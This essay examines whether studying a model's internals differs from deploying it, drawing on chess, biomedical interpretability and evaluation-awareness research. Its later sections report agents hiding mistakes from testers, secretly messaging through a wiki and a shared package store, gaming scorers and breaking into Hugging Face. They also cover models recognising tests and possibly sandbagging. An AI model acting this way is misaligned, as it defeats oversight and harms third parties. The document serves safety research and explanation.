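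If researchers used a short list to study a model's internals, they would decide in advance which few results anyone may see. That could work for a safety check, where a program could read all the activations and show the team only "pass", "fail" or "unclear". But a short list would defeat the purpose of a microscope, which is to find things that nobody thought of listing. A linguist with 32 prepared hypotheses about French could learn which of them the model supports, but she could not discover a new one from the results.

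### How much a readout can carry

A choice from n possible answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so an oracle limited to a short list of answers conveys little information. A microscope is near the opposite extreme, since it can convey far more to the people who read its results.

| Readout | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| A probe's yes or no | 1 bit |
| One answer from a list of 32 | 5 bits |
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
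| An answer of 500 tokens | about 8,300 bits |
| One activation vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each | 65,536 bits |
| Such a vector at each of 40 layers, for a prompt of 1,000 tokens | about 2.6 billion bits |

The activations at one layer for one token can hold as much information as nearly 4,000 tokens of text, so a single run of a microscope can give people far more information than an oracle's answer. If messages from a hostile superintelligence are safe only up to a few bits, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, even the first number recorded from a microscope exceeds that limit.

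These figures are upper limits, and a person takes in much less. If the viewing tool shows the twenty most active features out of 16 million, identifying each one takes about 24 bits, so the researcher receives fewer than 500 bits, plus whatever she infers from the labels. But the tool receives the full vector, and so does any program that acts on it.

A more fundamental reply is that a readout's influence depends on whether anything selected its contents for their effect on a reader. The size of the readout only limits how much such selection could achieve. A photograph of a riverbed contains millions of bits, but nobody worries about being manipulated by it, because nothing arranged the pebbles with a viewer in mind. A single "yes" from a skilled liar can do more harm than the photograph.

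This reply is strong for a plain predictor. Its activations can become extremely rich during training, but only because this helps it predict text that already exists. The training objective doesn't include any effect on a reader.

The reply fails if the model has acquired goals of its own. If those goals include misleading its inspectors, it could use the 65,536 bits in each vector to do so. It would have to do this without knowing which tools they will use, and while still predicting well. As with Byrnes's booby traps, that looks hard but not clearly impossible. Developers who aren't sure a model lacks such goals are therefore safer looking at one bit than at a billion.

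It also weakens if the developers trained the model on people's reactions, as they do with today's chatbots. Bengio and colleagues observe that training on human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them. The evaluators read the answers, not the activations, so this pressure reaches the activations only indirectly. A feature that tracks what the user would like to hear helps the chatbot flatter that user, not the researcher who finds the feature.

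How indirect the pressure is depends on the tool. Activations early in the network mostly describe the input text. Those near the end largely determine the next word, so a lens that turns them into words shows something very close to the model's answer, including whatever training did to make that answer pleasing. If a labelling model learned from human feedback, that training shapes its labels in the same way. A team could therefore record only numbers from a model trained just to predict text, without human feedback, and still read all its findings in descriptions written by a chatbot trained to please.

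## When learning from a model becomes using it

A study can use a model's abilities without the model influencing anyone, most simply by leaving people out. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports Olah's suggestion that insights from a microscope might guide actions "in some automated way". If a program reads the activations and acts on them, the model has no reader to flatter or mislead. But no reader learns anything either, and the arrangement becomes hard to distinguish from an ordinary product.

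Pleiades, a medical model with 7 billion weights, is a good example. Prima Mente trained it on human DNA, including the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. According to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the preprint that introduced the model, it detects early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy. For Alzheimer's, Pleiades processes fragments of DNA from a patient's blood, and a second network combines the resulting activations into one prediction for the patient. People use the model by having a program read its internals and return a diagnosis.

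A model used as a microscope therefore differs from a deployed one only if a person learns something from it and then decides what to do. Looking at activations instead of outputs isn't enough. It is less clear how much the person has to learn, and the best evidence comes from chess.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reported that its network contained many human chess concepts. Finding a concept that every strong player already has teaches people about the network but doesn't improve their chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. A journal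 version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then explores many possible continuations before the program picks a move. The researchers looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that the search had considered and rejected. If z_t⁺ stands for the activations at step t of the chosen line and z_t⁻ for those of a rejected one, a concept is a list of numbers v for which

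v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t,

with the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible, so that most of them are zero. (In practice the inequality needs a margin, because otherwise v = 0 would satisfy it.) In other words, v is a direction that is more active all the way along the good plan than along the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

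This method produces many directions, and the researchers wanted only those that somebody could learn from. As a student, they used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero whose best move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero on some of those positions and tested it on others. A student taught this way improved more than one taught on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate directions.

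To select for novelty, they checked whether they could rebuild each direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on games between human grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every thousand original candidates would pass both filters. The novelty test is a little weaker than it sounds, since an idea can be missing from a collection of games and still be familiar to players.

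The grandmasters then went through three phases:

1. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts.
2. Each studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's best continuations.
3. Each tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

One grandmaster solved 0 of 12 puzzles before the lesson and 5 of 12 after it. The other three went from 4 to 7 of 12, from 3 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it.

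These numbers are encouraging but small. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too low, because that split implies at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero. But the new puzzles may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that the lesson may simply have primed players to look for strange moves. They compared the student network with one taught on random positions, but had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

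The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, without being shown the concept vector v or a name for the concept. Schut and colleagues also used AlphaZero's moves to define the concepts, train the student network and mark the grandmasters' answers. They ran AlphaZero's search on every position they considered as an example of a concept, and they used activations from 17,184 positions to compare AlphaZero's games with human ones.

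A coach with access to AlphaZero could have obtained the same lines by asking for its best move in each position. But those queries would not have shown which positions belonged together, which the researchers learned from the activations. The work therefore consisted partly of inspecting the model's internals and partly of querying it on well-chosen positions. Both parts count as deployment by the purpose criterion, because the work aimed to make strong players stronger with what AlphaZero had learned.

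### Claims about blood and genes

Checking whether a model has learned something true is harder in medicine than in chess, where players can try a new idea in a game. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to find out how the model Pleiades detects Alzheimer's. Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, expected the answer to involve methylation, the chemical marking of DNA, because earlier research had linked methylation to the disease.

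Probes showed that the activations contained information about both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to find which features mattered for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The activations also represented certain lengths distinctively, including 167 base pairs, a typical length for DNA wrapped around a single protein spool plus a short linking piece.

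Next they tried to do without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful. A simple statistical formula based on these 11 measures reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a different cohort. (AUROC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Formulas based on methylation alone, or on the types of cell the DNA came from, scored 0.55 and 0.54. A formula combining all three kinds of measure scored 0.84.

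Goodfire doesn't say how many times it ran Pleiades. It must have run the model on many fragments to train the probes and the autoencoder, but the final formula uses only the fragment lengths from a blood test. This is a real case like that of the hospital that prescribes by a rule from a frozen model, except that the analysts ran the model to find the rule.

The test on a second cohort was a real check, because those patients differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and the formula could have failed. But the same researchers ran the test, on only 25 people, and the 95% confidence interval was 0.56 to 0.95, with the lower end barely better than guessing. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease, and says that validation in larger cohorts is under way. The result is a promising hypothesis, and Goodfire's *Life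 Sciences* page overstates it as "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a model of this kind.

The study was also meant to help develop a product. Goodfire explains that Prima Mente needed to narrow down the possible signals so that it could validate biomarkers experimentally and move towards approval by the FDA, the American drug regulator. That doesn't count against the science, but it makes the study hard to describe as only an inspection of the model.

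A more thorough check can produce evidence against the model. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov suppressed features one at a time and recorded how later features responded, which took 80,191 forward passes and produced a map of 96,892 connections. The two models agreed on 1,142 pairs of biological topics, over ten times as many as expected by chance. The map describes how features within the models affect one another, which does not by itself establish which genes control which.

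Kendiukhov compared the models' predictions with the results of CRISPRi, a laboratory technique that turns down a chosen gene in living cells. The predictions got the direction of the effect right 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing if increases and decreases were equally common. He concludes that the models encode which genes tend to be active together, not which ones cause changes in others. The agreement between the models was therefore weak evidence about cause and effect, since both had learned from the same kind of data and could easily share a mistake.

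*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a related study of over 107,000 features, found that the same two models had still learned a good deal about which proteins interact and which genes belong to the same pathway. Data from several tissues only marginally improved what Kendiukhov could recover about gene control, and he attributes the limitation to the models' representations. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software toolkit for DNA models, includes an autoencoder for such studies, which its developers call an initial step and not a fully validated tool for discovery.

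### Three people with the same move

One of AlphaZero's puzzles helps show how much a person can take from a model. White has a bishop to bring into play, and the grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero put it on g5, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That is usually a bad trade, since players value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together. Here White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and White would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

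Now imagine three players who reach this position.

Anna copies AlphaZero's recommendation. Ben has read a rule that somebody extracted from many such positions: provoke the pawn to h6 before placing the bishop on e3. Carla knows that provoking the pawn is meant to weaken the king so that the queen sacrifice works. She can test this by putting the pawn back on its original square and playing the same moves.

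All three play the bishop to g5, and so would anyone who had just asked AlphaZero. We can't tell from the move alone which of them has learned anything, so Schut and colleagues sensibly asked the grandmasters to summarize their thinking at each stage. The difference appears in later games, when Anna no longer has AlphaZero to copy. Ben plays his move again, even when the weakened king doesn't matter or Black has a better reply. Carla can see when the reason for the move no longer applies and do something else. She might also discover that AlphaZero had made a mistake.

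Doctors could be in the same three positions with Pleiades. A doctor who acts on the model's score for each patient is in Anna's position. One who uses Goodfire's 11 measures is in Ben's, and will often reach the decision the full model would have given. The newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* puts the full model's AUROC at about 0.82, not far above the formula's 0.78, though two tests with similar AUROCs can still disagree about many patients. A doctor in Carla's position would know why the fragments differ in people with Alzheimer's and could tell a real case from an effect of how the laboratory stored the blood. Nobody is in that position yet, because nobody has established the mechanism.

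Even Ben's kind of doctor knows something she could not have learned by asking the model. Pleiades can assign a patient a score, but it cannot report which property of the blood matters, so someone had to look inside it to find out. The gap between asking and looking inside is smaller with a language model, because people can ask for the general rule as well as the answer in a particular case. If the model states the same rule that researchers would have extracted from its activations, extracting it has not made anyone less reliant on the model. The extraction may still show whether the model actually follows the rule it states.

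Developers could insist that nothing from a model affects the world until a person understands it as well as Carla understands the bishop move. That would exclude a lot of valuable knowledge, which is part of what makes a powerful model worth studying. The best moves in Go or chess may depend on so many small considerations that no short explanation covers them, and Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture AlphaZero's concepts. But a laboratory that used what people couldn't understand would be back to copying the model.

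### Whether checking makes the difference

Understanding a reason is also not quite enough, because the reason may be false. A biologist could have explained Kendiukhov's map of connections as genes controlling each other, and the explanation would have sounded plausible until somebody did the experiment. This suggests a stricter view, that studying a model differs from deploying it with a delay only if someone independently checks the result.

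Suppose one hospital prescribes a drug to the patients a model selects. Another spends a year extracting the model's rule, prints it on a card and follows it. If the card reproduces the rule accurately, the same patients get the drug, and if the model was wrong about women, both hospitals will treat women wrongly. The second hospital's doctors now do the calculation themselves, but their patients still depend on the model being right. Suppose the hospital instead treats the rule only as a hypothesis, and first runs a clinical trial that could show it to be wrong. If the rule passes, the doctors have a reason to follow it even if the model turns out to be unreliable.

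A check has to be able to catch the model's mistakes. Suppose that one in ten of the claims researchers extract from a model is false, and that an experiment passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The share of false claims among those that pass is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%.

If the researchers check the model's claims only against the model itself, every claim passes and the share stays at 10%. Marking the grandmasters against AlphaZero's solutions measured whether they had learned from it, not whether those solutions were right. (They probably were, since AlphaZero plays chess far better than people do.) The new patients in the Alzheimer's study were a partial check, and the CRISPRi comparison was a strong one. Claims like these are still easier to check than a self-fulfilling forecast.

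The obvious objection to the stricter view is that it counts too many things as use. If acting on an unchecked rule from a model counts as using the model, then a doctor who follows a textbook dosage table she hasn't checked is using the pharmacologist who wrote it. Everyone who reads an encyclopedia would be using experts, and the word "using" would lose its meaning.

Part of this is easy to answer, because others have checked the table through trials, reviews and years of treating patients, even though the doctor hasn't. The stricter view requires only that somebody has checked the rule. When nobody has, people are similarly wary of experts. A surgeon who invented an operation last week would need permission before other surgeons adopted it, however clearly he had written it up.

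But the objection is right about the word "use". The doctor benefits from the pharmacologist's ability whether or not anyone has tested the table, and a company that finds a drug target inside its model benefits from the model however many trials follow. Once the company has checked the finding, it no longer depends on the model being right, but by the purpose criterion it has deployed the model whether or not it checks. That is a reasonable answer for a regulator who wants to know who profits from a powerful model, but for safety the dependence matters more.

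The most valuable findings can take the longest to check. If a model contained a promising rule for predicting Alzheimer's ten years before the first symptoms, a direct test would take ten years, and a clinic with worried patients would not want to wait. A clinic that used the rule before it was tested would depend on the model as much as one that ran the model on every blood sample. This use would also be harder to stop, because doctors who had learned the rule could keep applying it after the model was switched off.

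## Repeated study, selection and feedback

A frozen model retains no information between runs, though doctors can remember a model's rule for years. Each run starts from the same weights and leaves them unchanged, so one run can affect the next only if something outside the model saves a record of it. Without such a record, the model can't learn its examiners' habits or wait for them to relax, even over a year of study.

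A large number of runs still matters, because rare behaviour becomes likely to appear. If a model does something with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in N runs is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run, a million runs have a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and three million have a 95% chance. Researchers looking for rare failures want that chance to be high. But if the failure is an unusually persuasive falsehood, more runs also make it more likely that somebody has the falsehood in their results.

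A model doesn't need memory to be consistent, either. Since every run uses the same weights, a tendency to mislead readers about some topic can appear whenever that topic comes up. A reader who finds the same claim in fifty runs may mistake them for independent confirmations, though they all come from the same source.

### What carries over between runs

Saved text is the simplest link between runs. If a researcher pastes yesterday's conversation into today's prompt, the model processes it as though the conversation had never stopped. Files can also link runs. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes many instances during training in which GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for its later iterations on how to hide mistakes from testers. A laboratory that wants separate runs therefore has to clear both the conversation and any storage the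 model can write to.

Researchers themselves carry information from one run to the next. A linguist who finds a feature for French idioms on Monday may test it on proverbs on Tuesday, so Tuesday's input depends on Monday's activations. This is the same loop as in feature visualization, with a person in place of the search program. Another AI system can also fill that role. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a task, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt to make it misbehave. The auditor uses what it learned from earlier attempts, even though the model under study may start afresh each time.

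People also choose which results to keep. Suppose a team generates 1,000 explanations of a feature and publishes the one it finds most convincing. The team picked that explanation for its effect on readers, even though the model didn't, and some of what makes an explanation convincing is unrelated to whether it is true.

Studying a model can also change it, if developers use the results to decide which checkpoint to keep or which examples to use for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from Goodfire will work at OpenAI to analyse models during training runs, for debugging and alignment. Each checkpoint may be frozen while they examine it, but what they find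 can affect the next one.

Publication is the slowest route for feedback. Suppose researchers read a profit forecast from a frozen model's activations and publish it, and the company, like those in Armstrong and O'Rourke's test, earns more as a result. The next model learns from the higher profit and raises its forecast. If each new model learns mainly from the latest figures, the forecasts rise until they match the profits they produce. This happens even though every model was frozen while people studied it and none accounted for its own forecast's effect on profit.

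A developer could try to keep published readouts out of later training data. Keeping out their effects would be much harder because, for example, a record of higher profit doesn't show that a forecast caused part of it. Publications about interpretability can also teach later models how people study models.

### How much a choice can do

Choosing between checkpoints is a weak form of training, and its strength has a limit. As with an oracle's short list, picking one of n candidates adds at most log₂ n bits. One choice among 20 checkpoints therefore adds at most

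log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

If researchers choose between two versions of a model 200 times, training the chosen version further each time, their choices add up to 200 bits of information, about as much as twelve tokens of text from a vocabulary of 100,000. Predictable choices add less. A check that 99% of candidates pass supplies about 0.08 bits on average.

If each candidate has a chance p of possessing some trait, choosing one of n candidates yields a model with that trait with a probability of at most np. For a trait found in one model in a million, choosing among 20 raises the chance to at most one in 50,000. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other, so the real increase would usually be smaller.

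Gradient descent, the usual training method, is far more powerful than selection. At every step, it calculates whether a small increase in each weight would improve the training score, then adjusts all the weights together, so a model with a trillion weights can get a trillion adjustments in one step. If each of the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example contributed only a hundredth of a bit, training would supply 170 billion bits. Gradient descent can also build up a complicated ability through many small improvements, whereas a developer choosing between checkpoints can only take what training has already produced.

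A few bits can still matter if every choice favours models that look good. Suppose an inspection score is the sum of real safety and the appearance of safety, which vary independently and by equal amounts across 20 candidates. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will then average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in both real safety and appearance. Choosing it improves real safety, but by only half as much as the score rises. This gap can grow if the developer starts each generation from the last winner. Once the candidates no longer differ in real safety, the developer is selecting for appearance alone.

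### Discarding a model or correcting it

Olah thought of inspecting a model before deployment as a "mulligan", golf's term for a free second shot. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* adds that discarding a bad model and trying again could help a lot, as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the inspection tools.

Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 90 produce a safe model, nine produce a dangerous model that the developer's tools can detect, and one produces a dangerous model that they can't. If the developer discards every model that fails inspection and trains another, the chance that the accepted model is dangerous falls from 10% to 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. As long as the runs are independent, repeating this process doesn't make undetectable dangerous models more common among those that pass. On average, the developer needs about 1.1 training runs per accepted model.

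That changes if the developer revises the training method after each failure until a model passes, because the developer is then searching for a method whose models pass the tools' tests, much as gradient descent searches for weights. Whether or not the developer does this, if nine models in a row have failed, the method probably produces dangerous models more often than anyone supposed, so there is less reason to trust the tenth when it passes.

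Olah suggested using interpretability during training to reward a model for how it reaches an answer. He and his coauthors argued that feedback on answers alone can miss a problem that rarely shows up in the answers during training, and that feedback on the process might train the model to make the right decisions for the right reasons. Olah compared this to asking students to show their work.

In its simplest form, the idea adds a term to the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

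L = L_prediction + λD.

L_prediction measures the errors in the model's predictions, D is the tool's measure of how dangerous the model's internals look, and λ is the weight given to D. Olah and his coauthors warned that, without care, training for how a model looks in the interface "may lead to the model fooling us". Training reduces D, but D can be small either because the model is safe or because the tool no longer detects the danger. Researchers have since confirmed that training can shape a model's internals so that interpretability tools give misleading results.

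Hubinger's 2020 paper includes proposals in which training lowers an overseer's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. His version of microscope AI more cautiously uses transparency tools only to decide whether to halt. A decision to halt passes at most one bit from the tool to the developer, while a term in the training objective can influence every weight at every step.

In the made-up example, suppose that training on D made six of the nine recognisably dangerous models safe and taught the other three to pass. The share of dangerous models would fall from 10% to 4%, but discarding all nine had brought it down to 1.1%. With these numbers, training on D does better than discarding only if it hides fewer than about one in 90 of the problems it is meant to fix. It also leaves the developer with a tool that can't find the remaining dangerous models.

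The case for using feedback on a model's internals in training is stronger when discarding models is expensive. If nearly every training run failed, no developer could afford to keep starting again, and this feedback might be the only practical way to steer training towards a model people can understand. Hubinger's account of Olah's views describes this as a major benefit, but also notes the risk that the model only looks transparent.

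A developer could compromise by training on one tool's results and keeping a different tool for inspection. The second tool stays independent only if its results don't affect training. If the developer changes the training method whenever the second tool finds a problem, information about that tool also leaks into the model, though at a few bits per decision rather than through every weight at once.

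### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model can learn to recognise tests even if its training doesn't use interpretability tools. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) investigated how this evaluation awareness arose in o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They studied part of its reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training.

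They tested versions of the model from this period in situations that gave them a chance to misbehave, for example by falsifying a log or giving a review board false copies of their survey answers. Then they counted how often the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was an alignment test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI had described in September 2025. The training hadn't included alignment tests. On tests of ability, the model never called the situation an alignment test.

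Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's story. It increased on both kinds of test. In the log scenario, it rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Metagaming more likely rose because thinking about how its work will be graded often helps a model earn its reward.

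Safety training had mixed effects. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between late ability training and the released model, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell why. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In another scenario, where a high quiz score would keep the model from being released, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

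A model's written reasoning shows only the awareness that it puts into words. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized", so for newer models it has used tools that read the activations. An investigator with these tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

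These figures come from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the post, cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. That is a fair complaint, because awareness could lead a model to refuse to cooperate with an obvious trap or to try to conceal something. The scores also depend on the tools and the judge interpreting the activations correctly.

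In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI similarly reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI explains that more capable models are better at spotting invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response, so a test that fooled an earlier model may not work on a later one.

### How recognition changes behaviour

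People usually worry that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and one small experiment fits this worry. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reported giving Anthropic's models a task that gave them a chance to cheat. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

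Anthropic has also suppressed the activations that represent evaluation awareness, much as Gurnee and colleagues did in the blackmail scenario. The system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model also became more cooperative with misuse but changed little in deception or power-seeking. Even with the activations suppressed, it misbehaved less than the unmodified versions of two earlier models. Suspicion of a test may be part of how these models recognise a harmful request, in which case suppressing it would make them behave worse than they would in real use.

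A larger comparison, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found that all six models it studied behaved worse in a safety test than in similar real situations, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People fear the opposite, that models behave better when tested. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explains.

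In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The purpose they inferred for the test mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they presumably mistook the genuine warning for one of those instructions.

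Those figures alone could reflect differences between the runs, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the correct purpose and fell when it was told a wrong one. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, the experiment is good evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour in either direction. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though it underestimated all of them.

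A model might also do badly on purpose. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a warning in Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report that a model could hide dangerous abilities during a test, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. Researchers using such a model as a microscope might miss some of its knowledge if it does the relevant computation only when it treats the situation as real.

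This danger varies a lot between methods. Saving activations doesn't change the computation, so a model processing an old newspaper article can't detect the recording. A frozen model can detect that it is being studied only from its inputs or from changes to its activations, as when Sonnet 4.5 named concepts that researchers had planted in them. Recording a plain predictor's activations on ordinary text therefore carries a fairly low risk of evaluation awareness. An invented email from a scheming executive is much easier to recognise as a test.

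### A study that looks like real use

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, published by OpenAI, describes a method that uses real conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed. Researchers give a new model the beginning of each conversation and have it continue from there. When a task involves tools, a separate language model simulates their responses, based on a snapshot of the files and on what the real tools returned. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the conversation is simulated.

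If the simulation works, the model will act in the study as it would in use. This makes the results informative, but it also means a model that would deceive a customer will try to deceive the researcher standing in for the customer. The study then differs from deployment only in where the outputs go and how they are used.

Researchers therefore face a trade-off with models like Fable 5.2, which cheated less when it was told about the benchmark. Such a model is safer to study if it recognizes that it is being studied, but the study is then a less reliable guide to how it will behave for a customer. Models that do worse in tests, as in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, don't present this trade-off, because recognition makes studies of them both riskier and less representative.

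Feedback from real use can make the problem worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that when developers catch misbehaviour in deployment, they turn it into new tests and improve later models against them. Misbehaviour that happens only where nobody is monitoring escapes this process. If a model can tell when it is being monitored, developers may keep removing the failures they can see while leaving its tendency to misbehave when unmonitored.

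Models also make the reverse mistake of taking real work for a test. In 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in the real Codex records, they said they were being tested, although a person was waiting for the work. A model that makes this mistake may treat the person's files as fake.

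## Tools, networks and the test environment

A model that mistakes someone's real files for fake ones can damage those files only if something carries out what it writes. If a program carries it out, the model can affect the world without persuading a reader and without anyone publishing or acting on a finding.

### What a forward pass can touch

To record activations, a program copies the weights from disk into memory, reads a text, does the model's arithmetic on it and writes a list of numbers to a file. The programmer decides in advance where the file goes, how many numbers it holds and when the program stops. The model determines only the values of the numbers. It can't open a second file, because nothing in the program turns a number into an instruction to open one.

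The results file may still have effects when other software reads it, especially if it contains text rather than just numbers. For example, a viewer that displays a model's text as a web page may contact an outside server to fetch an image linked in that text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires strong isolation for code that models write and for software that "could be compromised while processing model outputs".

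When a model has tools, a program called a harness looks for commands in the model's text, runs them and adds the results to the next input. Each token still comes from an ordinary forward pass, but if the model writes a command to delete a folder, the harness deletes the folder. If the harness can run any code, the model has every permission that the harness has on that computer. A network connection also lets the model interact with any other computer that responds.

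It is hard to let a model read from a network without also letting it write, because reading a web page requires sending a request, and the request can carry information. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), OpenAI meant some of its agents to read the internet but not write to it. From May, they nevertheless used an obscure German programming wiki as a message board. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, and the agents kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages. Someone had to clean up the wiki, even though the agents hadn't hacked it. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that the agents also used more than ten other websites.

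### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models included a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards. OpenAI ran the tests with some safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities.

Each agent had a sandbox where it could run code and install software. The sandboxes had no direct internet access. They got their software from a package store on OpenAI's network, which many of them shared.

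METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were leaving each other notes through the package store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had accidentally received unsolvable tasks, and they began looking for ways to trick the program that scored them.

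Some agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package store. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

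The package store gave the separate runs a shared memory they otherwise lacked. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access. The prototype had also trained while an earlier message board was available. That may have taught it to look for another, though the report doesn't establish this.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity. Agents had been leaving notes since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the same kind of evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day the agents found a new way to leave notes. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on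 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

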